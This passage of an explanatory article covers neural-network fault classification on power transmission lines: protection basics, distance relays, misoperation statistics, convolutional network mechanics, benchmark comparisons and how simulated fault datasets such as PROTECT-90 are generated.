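# Deep-learning fault diagnosis on power transmission lines: training data, generalisation and the safety case

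## What line protection must do and how it goes wrong

Deep-learning fault diagnosis uses neural networks to recognise short circuits on power lines from voltage and current measurements. Researchers train the networks mostly on simulated waveforms. The trained model takes in a few hundredths of a second of signal and labels it as either no fault or a fault between particular conductors. Protective relays, the devices that signal a line's circuit breakers to open, have done a version of this job for about a century without machine learning. In *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 studies and found high accuracy on simulated data but little validation under real conditions.

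### Short circuits on a three-phase line

A transmission line carries power on three conductors, or phases, labelled a, b and c. Their alternating voltages are equal in size and peak a third of a cycle apart. In normal service the three currents are balanced in the same way, so they add up to almost zero at every instant and almost no current returns through the earth.

A fault is a short circuit between conductors, or between conductors and earth. It can happen when lightning arcs across an insulator, a tree touches a wire, or wind blows two wires together. Current flows into the short circuit, often at several times its normal value, and the voltage drops, most of all at the fault. The ten possible combinations of conductors fall into four types. The table describes low-resistance faults on a well-earthed network fed by conventional generators.

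| Family | Fault types | Currents | Voltages | Sequence components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-phase-to-earth | a, b or c to earth | One phase rises; the surplus returns through the earth | One phase sags | Positive, negative, zero |
| Phase-to-phase | ab, bc or ca | Two phases rise, equal and opposite | Two phases sag and move towards each other | Positive, negative |
| Two-phase-to-earth | ab, bc or ca to earth | Two phases rise; part of the current returns through the earth | Two phases sag | Positive, negative, zero |
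| Three-phase | abc | All three rise equally | All three sag equally | Positive only |

Oelhaf and colleagues note that three-phase faults are rare but severe. Most faults on high-voltage overhead lines involve one phase and earth. Fault resistance makes all these patterns less distinct. For example, a short circuit through a dry tree may hardly raise the current.

The last column of the table rests on a piece of bookkeeping that Charles Fortescue published in 1918. Any three unbalanced currents are the sum of three tidy sets. The positive-sequence set is the normal one, with three equal currents peaking in the order a, b, c. The negative-sequence set has three equal currents peaking in the reverse order, and it appears when the phases are unequal. In the zero-sequence set all three currents rise and fall together, so they cannot return through one another and need a path through the earth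 or a neutral wire. The zero-sequence current is simply the average of the three phase currents:

I0 = (Ia + Ib + Ic) / 3

Suppose phase a carries 3,000 amperes into the earth and the other phases carry nothing. The zero-, positive- and negative-sequence currents are then 1,000 amperes each. If 3,000 amperes instead flow out along phase b and back along phase c, the phase currents sum to zero, so the zero-sequence current is also zero, while the positive- and negative-sequence currents are about 1,730 amperes each. A relay can therefore detect whether earth is part of the circuit by adding the three phase currents.

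### From the conductor to the breaker

No relay could withstand 200,000 volts at its terminals, so instrument transformers first scale down the line's current and voltage. Current transformers reduce thousands of amperes to a nominal 1 or 5, and voltage transformers reduce the line voltage to around 100 volts. A digital relay samples these reduced signals a thousand times a second or more, extracts the 50 or 60 Hz component and runs its tests. If they indicate a fault, the relay energises the breaker's trip coil. The breaker separates its contacts, and the arc between them goes out when the current next passes through zero.

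All of this has to happen within roughly a tenth of a second. During a nearby fault, generators cannot deliver their full power to the grid, so they speed up, and if the fault lasts too long they fall out of step with the rest of the system. A typical relay needs 15 to 30 milliseconds, about one cycle of the waveform, and a typical transmission breaker another 40 to 60. If the breaker fails to open, a backup scheme opens the surrounding breakers after a further 100 to 200 milliseconds. A classifier that needs 50 milliseconds of fault waveform before its label settles would therefore take longer than a typical relay, delaying the point at which the breaker starts to open.

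### Distance protection, worked through

The most common way to decide whether a fault lies on the protected line is to measure how far away it is. A line's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, is proportional to its length. On a transmission line, most of that impedance is reactance, the part due to magnetic fields. A distance relay divides voltage by current to find the impedance between the relay and the fault, which indicates the distance.

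A line 100 km long with a reactance of 0.4 ohm per km has a total reactance of 40 ohms. Suppose a three-phase fault occurs 30 km from the relay, which measures 60,000 volts and 5,000 amperes on each phase. Dividing the voltage by the current gives 12 ohms, and dividing that by 0.4 ohm per km gives the distance to the fault, 30 km.

The relay then compares the 12 ohms with its zones. Engineers commonly set zone 1 to about 80% of the line, here 32 ohms, and let the relay trip at once for any fault inside it. Zone 2 might reach 120% of the line, or 48 ohms, with a delay of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Zone 3 reaches further to back up more distant equipment, with a delay of about a second. Twelve ohms is well inside zone 1, so the relay trips without delay, provided a separate check confirms that the fault is in front of it.

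Zone 1 stops short of the far end of the line because measurements are imperfect. If zone 1 covered the full 40 ohms, a relay that measures 5% low would read a fault at 41 ohms, just beyond the next substation, as 39 ohms and trip a healthy line. With the margin, a fault at 90 km, or 36 ohms, falls into zone 2, so this relay waits before tripping. The relay at the opposite end, only 10 km from the fault, trips at once, and on many lines it can signal the first relay over a communication link to trip without waiting.

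### Why the fault type matters

So far we have assumed that the relay divides the right voltage by the right current. A distance relay has six measuring loops to choose from, one for each phase to earth and one for each pair of phases. For a fault between phases a and b, it divides the difference between their voltages by the difference between their currents. For a fault from phase a to earth, it divides the phase a voltage by the phase a current, corrected for the earth return, whose impedance differs from the conductor's.

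The correction is large because the zero-sequence reactance on many lines is about three times the positive-sequence value. If the fault at 30 km is from phase a to earth, and no load current flows, dividing phase voltage by phase current without the correction gives (12 + 12 + 36) / 3 = 20 ohms, and the relay would place the fault at 50 km. Using the wrong loop can also cause the dangerous error of placing a fault too close. In a two-phase-to-earth fault with some resistance, one of the two earth loops tends to give too short a distance, so a fault on the next line may appear to be inside zone 1.

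Protection engineers call the identification of faulted conductors phase selection. One widespread method compares the angles of the negative- and zero-sequence currents. With phase a as the reference, the two line up for a fault from a to earth and are about 120 degrees apart, in one direction or the other, for a fault from b or c to earth. They also line up for a fault from b and c to earth, so the relay needs a further check, such as comparing the impedances of the candidate loops. Inverter-based generation can also distort these angles. A relay that trips single phases needs an explicit phase selector, which a learned fault classifier would replace or check. Many other designs distinguish fault types only implicitly, through the way each relay measures, which is how Oelhaf and colleagues describe conventional relays.

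The label also matters for single-phase tripping. Most single-phase faults are arcs that go out once the current stops. If the breaker has a separate mechanism for each phase, the relay can open only the faulted phase, leave the other two carrying power, and reclose after half a second or more.

Some classification errors have much worse consequences than others, although an accuracy score counts them all equally. If the fault is on phase a and the selector picks a and b, the relay opens all three phases, which clears the fault but takes the line out of service for a while. If the selector picks b instead, the breaker opens a healthy conductor while phase a keeps feeding the arc.

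### Four tasks that share a waveform

Papers on learned protection often use "fault diagnosis" for several jobs at once. For the fault at 30 km, they separate like this:

- **Detection:** there is a short circuit.
- **Classification:** it runs from phase a to earth.
- **Location:** it is 30 km from the substation.
- **Identification of the faulted line:** it is on this line, and not on the next one or on a parallel circuit.

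Oelhaf and colleagues rank detection, classification and location in order of increasing complexity and group each study under the most advanced task it attempts. Eleven of their studies deal with detection alone and 43 with location. Of those 43, 19 concern transmission, and only one of the 19 includes a hardware-in-the-loop test. The ranking suits a survey but can mislead a grid operator, because success at one task does not carry over to the others. A fault from phase a to earth 5 km beyond the far substation produces much the same waveforms as one 5 km before it. A classifier would be correct to label both "a to earth", but a relay that tripped on that label would wrongly open the breaker for the fault beyond the substation. Something other than the label has to establish which line the fault is on before the breaker opens.

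Fault location can also be useful when it plays no part in tripping the line. In Tran's scheme, one of those in the review, a small neural network corrected the distance estimate of a conventional relay on a 118.5 km line in Vietnam. In replayed tests, the average location error fell from 0.92% to 0.42%, an improvement of about 0.6 km. That would help a repair crew in difficult country, and the relay's decision to trip does not depend on the correction.

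### Dependability and security

Protection can fail to operate when it should, or operate when it should not. Engineers call the degree to which it avoids the first failure dependability, and the degree to which it avoids the second security. Security in this sense does not refer to cybersecurity.

When dependability fails, the fault continues, conductors and transformers overheat, and relays farther away must clear the fault later, disconnecting more of the network. When security fails, a healthy line is disconnected and its power shifts at once to neighbouring lines. This may go unnoticed on a quiet day, but during a storm, with other lines already out, the extra load can push the next line over its limit. The *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) from WECC, the western regional reliability body, warns that misoperations can cascade into events that cut off customers' supply.

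Reducing missed faults usually increases wrong trips, and vice versa. Suppose two relays each miss 1% of faults and each trip wrongly in 1% of the disturbances that call for no trip, and their errors are independent. If either relay can open the breaker, the pair misses only 0.01% of faults but trips wrongly in nearly 2% of those disturbances. If both must agree, the pair misses nearly 2% of faults but trips wrongly in only 0.01% of those disturbances. Assuming independence is optimistic, since two relays with the same wrong setting or the same faulty current transformer fail together.

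### How often protection misoperates

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grid, collects reports of every misoperation, meaning a trip that should not have happened, came too late or never came. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations against 19,370 protection system operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. The 2024 count was the lowest in five years. The most common causes were incorrect settings and relay failures or malfunctions. The stakes are clearer from significant transmission events than from the misoperation rate, since 34 of the 60 events in 2024 involved a misoperation.

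The rate is the share of protection operations that were misoperations, so it can rise simply because protection had to act less often. In the northeastern region it jumped from 8.3% to 12.3% in a year. Misoperations there rose from 145 to 191, partly because of flooding, but operations also fell from 1,752 to 1,559, which NERC attributes to causes such as milder weather and better tree-trimming. The 5.6% rate is not directly comparable with a neural network's 1% error on a test set, because it leaves out all the hours in which protection correctly did nothing.

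NERC released its next edition, covering 2025, on 24 June 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026). Regional figures for 2025 show no common trend. In the western region, WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations for the last quarter, or 4.3%, slightly below the region's 4.5% for all of 2024. In Texas the rate was 6.0%, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*, up from 4.3% the year before on NERC's counts. Incorrect settings, logic or design caused 25% of the Texas misoperations, and 17% had no known cause. Another 18% came from "AC systems", the circuits that bring current and voltage measurements to the relay. A neural network fed by the same circuits would be just as exposed to faults in them. It might avoid some of the settings errors, but its training data would have to suit the line as carefully as settings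 do now.

Most misoperations are failures of security. *NERC MISOPS*, a 2021 study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category and that line protection was responsible for the majority of misoperations. In the last quarter of 2025, the western region had 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations, or 4.3%. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* classes only six of them as failures to trip or slow trips, which it treats as the more harmful kind. A model that halved unnecessary trips would substantially lower the misoperation rate, but it could still do more harm than good if it missed a few more faults.

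### Three uses of a diagnosis

The same label, "phase a to earth", can serve three purposes. One is diagnosis, in which an engineer reads the label beside the recorded waveforms, hours or days after the breaker has opened, to work out what happened and where to send a crew. A wrong label wastes time, but the engineer can often catch it by looking at the waveforms.

When the label is used as advice, it goes to a control-room operator who has minutes or less to decide whether to put a tripped line back into service. A wrong label can lead the operator to re-energise a line that still has a fault, or to leave a sound line out of service while the rest of the network is under strain. The operator can check the label against alarms, weather and a telephone call to the substation, but only if the pressure to decide leaves time to question it.

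In automatic tripping, the model's label helps to open the breaker within tens of milliseconds, so no person can step in. Oelhaf and colleagues list trip signals, alarms and taking no action as outputs of a typical machine-learning pipeline. Switching the output from an alarm to a trip may take a single line of code, but a wrong trip takes a power line out of service, while a wrong alarm takes up someone's attention.

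## How a convolutional network classifies a fault from waveforms

The network computes a fault label in the same way whether the label goes into an engineer's report or a trip circuit. It multiplies a window of samples by weights fixed during training, adds up the products, and repeats this through several layers until it has a score for each class. Nobody programs in impedance, line length or sequence components, so the network must learn any use it makes of them from labelled examples.

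### From samples to a matrix

The input is a table with one row per time step and one column per channel (a measured voltage or current). A conventional relay at one end of a line measures three voltages and three currents, which gives six columns. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact detector whose input has 48 columns, because it receives synchronised measurements from eight relay locations. At 6,400 samples per second, its 20-millisecond window has 128 rows, so each decision uses 6,144 numbers.

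These numbers differ enormously in size. On a 90,000-volt line the phase voltages peak at about 73,500 volts, while the load current may be a few hundred amperes. Designers therefore standardise each value x before it enters the network:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in the training data. If a current has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,500 amperes, a fault peak of 6,000 amperes becomes 4. The same μ and σ apply to every later window, so a large current stays large after scaling. Dividing each window by its own highest value would remove the difference in size, and a balanced load current of 600 amperes would look much like a three-phase fault current of 6,000 amperes.

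### A convolution by hand

A convolution slides a short set of weights, called a kernel, along the window. At each position t it multiplies the weights by the samples underneath and adds up the products. For one filter:

y(t) = b + Σ w(c, k) · x(c, t + k)

The sum runs over every channel c and over k from 0 to K − 1, where K is the kernel width. The constant b is called the bias. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so it responds to a pattern wherever the pattern occurs in the window.

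Take a single current with four samples per cycle, scaled so that normal samples are 1 or −1. After the sixth sample a fault makes the current five times larger:

1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −5, −5, 5, 5

Let the kernel be (−1, 0, −1) and the bias −1. In a steady alternating current, samples half a cycle apart cancel, so the first position gives −1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = −1. The fifth position covers the samples 1, 1 and −5, and gives −1 + 0 + 5 − 1 = 3. The complete output is:

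−1, −1, −1, −1, 3, 3, −1, −1

The result then passes through an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0. The bias acts as a threshold. If the current had risen by only half, as it might when load increases, the output would have been −0.5 and the ReLU would have set it to zero. Max-pooling then keeps the larger of each pair, giving 0, 0, 3, 0. This halves the length of the sequence and makes the output slightly less sensitive to the exact timing of the jump.

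This filter misses a fault that starts half a cycle later. The current then jumps from −1 to 5, the filter outputs −5, and the ReLU sets that to zero. A second filter with the kernel (1, 0, 1) would detect this fault, which is one reason a layer has dozens of filters.

A filter can also combine channels. If it has weights of 1/3 on the three phase currents at one instant and zero everywhere else, it outputs the zero-sequence current, so the first layer can indicate whether earth is part of the circuit.

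### Scores, probabilities and the training loss

After the last convolution, the network averages each filter's response over the window and passes the averages to an output layer, which computes a weighted sum for each class. Softmax turns these scores s into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

Suppose there are three classes, with scores of 4 for "a to earth", 1 for "a to b" and 0 for "no fault". The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The probabilities add up to one (apart from rounding) whatever the input is, so even a window unlike anything in the training data gets a label.

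Training compares the probabilities with the true label through the cross-entropy loss, −ln p(true class). If the fault really runs from a to earth, the loss in this example is 0.07. If it runs from a to b, the loss is 3.07. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back to the first layer to find how the loss would change with each weight, and the optimiser then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

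w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The step size η is called the learning rate. Oelhaf and colleagues train their detector with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the steps for each weight. They start with a learning rate of 0.001 and go through the training windows 12 times in batches of 256.

A detector that only has to distinguish a fault from no fault needs a single score, s. The function 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) converts s into the probability of a fault, p, and the detector indicates a fault when p exceeds a threshold. The loss is −ln p for a fault window and −ln(1 − p) for any other, with extra weight on the rarer class to offset its smaller number of examples.

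### Counting the weights of a real detector

The detector has three convolutional blocks with 64, 128 and 128 filters and kernels 7, 7 and 3 samples wide. Each block also contains batch normalisation, which keeps the filter responses at a similar scale and adds two learned numbers per filter. With one bias per filter, the count is:

| Stage | Weights and biases | Batch normalisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
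| Block 1 | 48 × 7 × 64 + 64 = 21,568 | 128 | 21,696 |
| Block 2 | 64 × 7 × 128 + 128 = 57,472 | 256 | 57,728 |
| Block 3 | 128 × 3 × 128 + 128 = 49,280 | 256 | 49,536 |
| Output layer | 128 + 1 = 129 | none | 129 |
| Whole network | | | 129,089 |

For eleven classes, the output layer needs 128 × 11 + 11 = 1,419 parameters instead of 129, which raises the total by 1% to 130,379. A softmax function outputs eleven probabilities instead of one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

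Moving from detection to classification can change the labels more than the network. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, train classifiers on the ten fault types plus an eleventh class for every window in which no fault begins, including windows from the middle of a fault. A classifier trained this way outputs the fault type when the fault starts, then correctly outputs "no onset" while the fault continues. The detector's labels mark a fault for as long as it lasts, so anyone who turned the detector into an eleven-class model would have to choose between the two conventions.

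The kernel sizes also determine how much of the waveform each filter covers. If each of the two pooling steps halves the sequence, a filter in the third block covers 30 consecutive samples, or 4.7 milliseconds. The half-cycle comparison in the worked example needs more than 64 samples at this sampling rate, so no filter in the detector can make it. The filters must instead respond to slopes, sudden steps and relations between channels, and the final averaging step combines their outputs over the whole window. Averaging also weakens the effect of a fault that has only just entered the window.

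One pass through the network takes about 8 million multiplications if the convolutions preserve the length of their input, which is few for a modern processor. *One-Cycle Fault Classification and Faulted-Line Identification on the PROTECT-90 Dataset* (Abukhousa, Qwbaiban and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller network took 0.53 milliseconds per window on an ordinary processor, after the 20 milliseconds needed to collect the samples. With a 5-millisecond window, the total fell to 5.6 milliseconds, and accuracy on four broad fault types was still 99.84%. The windows start at the exact moment of the fault, which is taken from the simulation's records, whereas a relay would first have to detect that moment.

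### History: from the 1990s to the first convolutional classifiers

Researchers applied neural networks to relaying long before they used convolutional ones. Radhi, Zayer and Dakhil (2021), in *Classification and direction discrimination of faults in transmission lines*, begin their review with a network that Sidhu, Singh and Sachdev published in April 1995. It used voltage and current samples to determine whether a fault was in front of the relay or behind it. Over the next two decades, other groups built networks for fault location, distance protection and fault classification. Many of these were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and designers often computed features from the waveform to use as the network's input.

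One-dimensional convolution came to transmission-line diagnosis from other fields. In 2016 Kiranyaz, Ince and Gabbouj used it to classify heartbeats, and Ince and colleagues used it to find faults in electric motors. The same year, Wei, Gong and colleagues used a convolutional network to separate faults on a transmission line from those outside it and to select the faulted phases. In 2018 Guo and colleagues combined a convolutional network with wavelets to detect earth faults in distribution networks. *Real-time Faulted Line Localization and PMU Placement in Power Systems* (2018) adapted AlexNet, a network designed for photographs, to identify the faulted line.

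Some of the early studies used very little data. In 2021, Radhi and colleagues simulated 88 patterns on a 132 kV system, trained a network on 60 and tested it on 28, so a single mistake would change the accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. They report an accuracy of 98.16% in one table and 100% in another. The network has four outputs, one for each phase and one for earth. A phase output of 1 means a fault in front of the relay, −1 a fault behind it, and 0 no fault on that phase. The four outputs can describe every fault type and its direction, but they can also produce combinations that match no real fault, which a softmax over fixed classes cannot do.

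### Raw waveforms, wavelets and images

Early designers computed features because their networks were small and waveforms contain a lot of redundant detail. Wavelet features are the most common. A discrete wavelet transform passes the signal through a high-pass and a low-pass filter, keeps every second sample of each output, and repeats the process on the low-pass output. This separates fast transients from the slower 50 or 60 Hz wave and preserves roughly when each transient occurred.

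Tunio, Hashmani and colleagues (2024), in *Fault detection and classification in overhead transmission lines through comprehensive feature extraction*, argue for this approach on the grounds that raw fault signals are irregular and noisy. They simulated a 155 km, 500 kV line in Pakistan at 20,000 samples per second, extracted wavelet features from the currents, and classified the faults with a temporal convolutional network, whose kernels skip samples. A kernel of width k that takes every d-th sample spans (k − 1)d + 1 samples, so doubling d from layer to layer quickly widens the span of samples the network covers. With k = 3, six such layers cover 127 samples, almost the whole 128-sample window of the detector above.

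The reported accuracy was 99.9%, but it fell when fault resistance was very high or when the fault began at a very low angle on the wave. Both conditions weaken the transient from which the wavelet features are extracted. These features also depend on the sampling rate. At 20,000 samples per second, the first high-pass band covers 5,000 to 10,000 Hz, but a relay that takes 1,000 samples per second records nothing above 500 Hz.

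Each step of a wavelet transform is a convolution with a fixed kernel, followed by discarding every second value. A convolutional network can learn such a kernel if it helps, so the transform is worth adding only if it saves training data or computation. Radhi and colleagues quote an earlier comparison in which convolutional networks reached 99.99% on raw waveforms, 100% on normalised ones and 96.11% on wavelet coefficients, while a fully connected network on wavelet features reached 80.76%. These results favour raw input, although the wavelet version of the convolutional network had fewer than half as many parameters as the raw and normalised versions.

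Designers can also turn the waveforms into pictures, as Khabaz does in *Fault Classification in Transmission Lines Utilizing Imaging Time-Series and Convolutional Neural Networks*. In a wavelet image, for example, time runs along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness shows the strength of the signal. Designers can then reuse networks built for photographs. But the conversion adds a computing step and can lose information. A picture that shows only signal strength loses the sign of the current, and scaling each picture's brightness separately loses its size. For a decision within milliseconds, raw samples are the simplest input, and the benchmark results below suggest that they are good enough.

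### Comparing model families on equal terms

Most published scores come from different simulations, so comparing them reveals little about which kind of network is best. The framework paper by Oelhaf and colleagues avoids this problem by training and testing several models on the same 9,022 simulated faults from PROTECT-90, a public dataset of a 90 kV double-circuit line. It puts all windows from one episode in the same set, either training or test.

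One of the models is MOMENT, a network with about 341 million parameters, pre-trained on other time series. The researchers froze it and trained only a small output stage on top, either a linear layer or a perceptron. They scored classification by macro-F1 and location by the average error as a share of line length:

| Model | Macro-F1, 20 ms | Macro-F1, 50 ms | Location error, 20 ms | Location error, 50 ms |
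|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.991 | 0.990 | 10.20% | 9.92% |
| Convolutional network | 0.999 | 0.999 | 9.65% | 9.09% |
| Frozen MOMENT, perceptron output | 0.985 | 0.989 | 10.59% | 8.90% |
| Frozen MOMENT, linear output | 0.953 | 0.975 | 14.82% | 14.99% |

Macro-F1 is the right score here because almost 90% of the windows contain no fault onset. A model that always predicted "no onset" would be 89.7% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.09.

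The convolutional network classifies best. It has about 141,000 parameters, compared with the perceptron's 616,000, because its filters reuse their weights along the window. It differs slightly from the detector above in that its kernels are five samples wide in all three blocks. Its lead over the perceptron is small and depends partly on the settings. With a different learning rate, the perceptron reached 0.996 at 20 milliseconds. Abukhousa and colleagues found no difference when both kinds of network had every channel. Each scored 99.84%, or two errors in 1,230 test faults.

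Simpler models did much worse on the raw samples. A linear classifier scored 0.095 at 20 milliseconds, hardly better than always answering "no onset". One likely reason is that the same fault half a cycle later has the opposite sign, as in the worked example, so a linear score that rises for one falls for the other. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, scored 0.745, but this rose to 0.967 when the researchers changed one setting, so model rankings based on a single configuration may be unreliable.

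The framework paper also tested a conventional phase selector, which compares zero-sequence with positive-sequence current and checks which phase currents have risen. It scored 0.83 at 20 milliseconds, but this figure covers only windows with faults, so it is not directly comparable with those in the table. The selector was a textbook version, without the filtering that a commercial relay would add.

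### Why the type is easier than the place

No model in the table comes close to locating faults accurately, and longer windows barely help. An average error of 9 to 10% is 9 to 10 km on a 100 km line, about half the safety margin that zone 1 of a distance relay leaves at the far end.

Classifying a fault and locating it depend on different features of the waveform. If the fault is on phase b instead of phase a, thousands of amperes appear on a different conductor. If it moves from 30 to 31 km along the line in the earlier example, the reactance to the fault changes from 12 to 12.4 ohms. Fault resistance, source strength and the line's own impedance can all change the currents more than that extra kilometre does, and the simulations vary all three. The learned models receive only the waveforms, so they have to separate these effects without knowing the line's parameters.

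The fault type can also be identified from almost any location. With measurements from one relay location instead of eight, the small convolutional network of Abukhousa and colleagues still identified 99.11% of fault types, but its accuracy at naming the faulted line fell from 100% to 65.12%. With voltages alone, it scored 99.59% on type and 53.09% on the line. Parallel circuits connect to the same busbars and share their voltages, so a network that found the right pair of circuits and then guessed between them would name the correct line about half the time. With currents alone, line accuracy returned to 100%. The perceptron showed the same pattern, which suggests that the errors came from missing information rather than a weakness of convolution.

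Distance estimates also become less accurate with fewer measurement locations. In the framework paper, the perceptron's average error at 20 milliseconds rose from 10.2% with all eight locations to 19.7% with the two ends of one line and 22.2% with a single relay. If faults were spread evenly along the line, always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of 25%.

A conventional method, which calculates the distance to the fault from synchronised voltages and currents, was far more accurate with data from the same two ends. Its average error was 2.7% once its measurements had settled. The comparison is not quite fair, because Oelhaf and colleagues also gave this method the line's impedance, the identity of the faulted line and the fault type. However, a utility knows the impedance reasonably well, and a network that has to infer it from waveforms starts at a disadvantage.

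## How simulated fault records are made and what they leave out

The networks compared above learned from simulated short circuits. To make such a record, an engineer describes a line, its loads and its power sources in software, connects a resistor between chosen conductors, and computes the resulting voltages and currents. The simulation settings specify which conductors were connected, so nobody has to label the record separately. But the network can learn only from conditions that someone included in the simulation.

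### Why researchers simulate faults

A deep network needs thousands of examples, far more than one line can supply. Waqas, Rafique and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Operational Data Generation for Deep Learning Applications in Power Transmission Lines*, list earlier studies with training sets of 25,000 to 228,690 examples. If a line has three faults a year and one in fifty involves all three phases, its owner would wait about 17 years for a single three-phase example. Making faults on purpose is impractical on a working grid, as *Ensemble learning based transmission line fault classification* notes.

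Utilities have recordings from many lines but often treat them as confidential. *High-precision fault inception time detection in active distribution networks* uses waveforms from two Chinese substations, and two provincial power companies had to approve their use. Recordings also tend to lack labels. A fault recorder stores the waveform, and someone has to work out afterwards whether it shows a fault and, if so, its type and location.

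In a scoping review of 119 studies from 2020 to 2024, Oelhaf and colleagues found that only 16.0% used real-world data. Most (82.5%) gave no access to their data, and two studies (1.7%) released code or models. More than half (52.1%) did not report the sampling frequency, which is needed to reconstruct the network's input.

Waqas and colleagues tried to enlarge a small dataset with generated examples. They compressed the waveforms, trained a generative network to imitate the compressed versions, and converted its output back into waveforms. A classifier trained on 270 original examples per class was 50.93% accurate. Adding 9,000 generated examples per class raised accuracy to 86.07%, but adding 3,000 gave lower accuracy than adding 1,500. They call the original examples real, but took them from the dataset of an earlier classifier that they list as trained on simulations. The experiment therefore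 doesn't establish how well the method works on recordings. A generator trained on a few hundred faults also has no examples of conditions absent from those faults.

### From a line model to a labelled waveform

The engineer starts with the line's resistance, reactance and capacitance per kilometre. A simple model lumps these into a few circuit elements. More detailed models also represent the time a disturbance takes to travel along the line, about a third of a millisecond per 100 km. One of these, the Bergeron model, calculates the conditions at each end from those at the other end one travel time earlier. *Dataset for Testing Transmission Line Protections* (2025) uses it for a 500 kV ring that includes a nuclear plant and a wind farm.

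Nobody models the whole grid in this detail. At the edge of the model, an ideal voltage source behind an impedance, called a Thévenin equivalent, stands in for everything beyond. Engineers describe its strength by its short-circuit power S, which gives the impedance at a line voltage V:

Z = V² / S

At 90 kV, a source of 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) has an impedance of 8.1 ohms and can drive about 6,400 amperes into a three-phase fault at its terminals. A 90 MVA source has an impedance of 90 ohms and can drive only about 580 amperes. A 50-megawatt load draws about 320 amperes, so a fault fed by the weaker source may be hard to detect from current alone.

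The program then computes the waveforms. A root-mean-square (RMS) simulation calculates only the size and angle of the 50 or 60 Hz wave. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the instantaneous values in steps of microseconds. *Controlled Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) uses EMT simulation because it captures distortion and fast transients within a cycle.

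Take the earlier fault at 30 km, with a reactance of 12 ohms, on a 90 kV line. At 50 Hz, 12 ohms corresponds to an inductance L of 0.038 henries. Ignoring resistance and the source's own impedance, the current changes in each time step Δt by

Δi = v · Δt / L

If the fault starts when the phase voltage is at its peak of 73,500 volts, the current rises by about 19 amperes in the first 10 microseconds. The program then updates the voltage and repeats the calculation, 100,000 times for each second of waveform. A full simulation solves such equations for every phase and component together.

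The point on the voltage wave at which the fault starts, called the inception angle θ, matters a great deal. If the voltage is V sin(ωt + θ), the current in this simplified circuit is

i(t) = (V / X) · [cos θ − cos(ωt + θ)]

If a fault begins at the voltage peak, θ is 90 degrees and the current swings evenly between about +6,100 and −6,100 amperes. If it begins at a zero crossing, θ is 0 and the whole wave shifts to one side, so the current reaches about 12,200 amperes half a cycle later. On a real line, resistance makes this offset die away over a few cycles. A training set in which every fault began at the voltage peak would contain no such offsets, and a network trained on it could locate a fault too close because of the larger current.

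The solver produces many more points than a relay would record, so the software has to discard many of them. At 6,400 samples per second, a component at 6,000 Hz looks exactly like one at 400 Hz. Real recorders remove such components with a low-pass filter before sampling, and a faithful simulation does the same before discarding points. *PROTECT-90* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) describes the solver and the dataset's sampling rate but mentions no such filter.

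Finally, the script copies the fault type, position and start time from its own settings into the label. These labels contain no human error, but someone still has to decide how to label a window that only partly overlaps a fault. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) checked the labels in their data and found that an overlap of 1/240 of the window was enough for it to be labelled a fault. In a 50-millisecond window of 480 samples, that is two samples, or about 0.2 milliseconds. A model that classifies such a window as healthy is scored as missing a fault, even though the window contains almost no fault data.

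### Fixed values or random draws

The designer also has to choose which faults to simulate. For example, covering every combination of three fault resistances, three positions and three inception angles takes 27 simulations per fault type, or 270 for all ten types. Adding three source strengths and three load levels raises the total to 2,430, but the training data still include only three fault resistances.

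With random sampling, 270 simulations can have 270 different resistances, positions and angles, and varying the source strength as well needs no extra runs. But random draws may miss a difficult combination. The chance that resistance, position and angle all fall in the top tenth of their ranges is one in a thousand, so 270 draws will probably include no such case. A fixed grid that contains the extreme values is certain to include one.

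*Multi-Scale CNN-LSTM for Short-Circuit Fault Diagnosis of Shipboard Power System* uses a fixed grid of three inception angles, three resistances and four network branches, which gives 36 combinations. The dataset has 198 three-phase faults, so each combination appears five or six times on average. If these near-copies appear in both the training and test data, the test is easier than it looks.

Random sampling also requires a choice of distribution. *DER-Fault* (2026), a set of 19,800 simulated cases on a distribution network, draws fault resistance uniformly between 0.05 and 25 ohms, so only about 4% of its faults have a resistance below 1 ohm. A designer who cared most about solid short circuits would sample low resistances more often.

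### What PROTECT-90 contains

Most of the benchmark scores in the previous section came from PROTECT-90. Its simulated network has three substations in a row, with two parallel circuits between each pair of neighbours. External sources feed the two outer substations, and loads draw power at the middle one and at one end. Relays at both ends of all four circuits give eight measuring locations. In about half the episodes, the second circuit of a section is out of service, and the source at one end is also disconnected about half the time.

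Each of the 9,022 episodes lasts one second and contains one fault, which starts between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds into the record. That interval covers 15 cycles, so faults begin at every point on the wave. Before each run, the script draws new values for the line, the loads, the sources and the fault. The ranges are wide for a single 90 kV network, but each leaves out conditions that a relay elsewhere could meet:

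| Quantity | Range in PROTECT-90 | Real conditions outside it |
|---|---|---|
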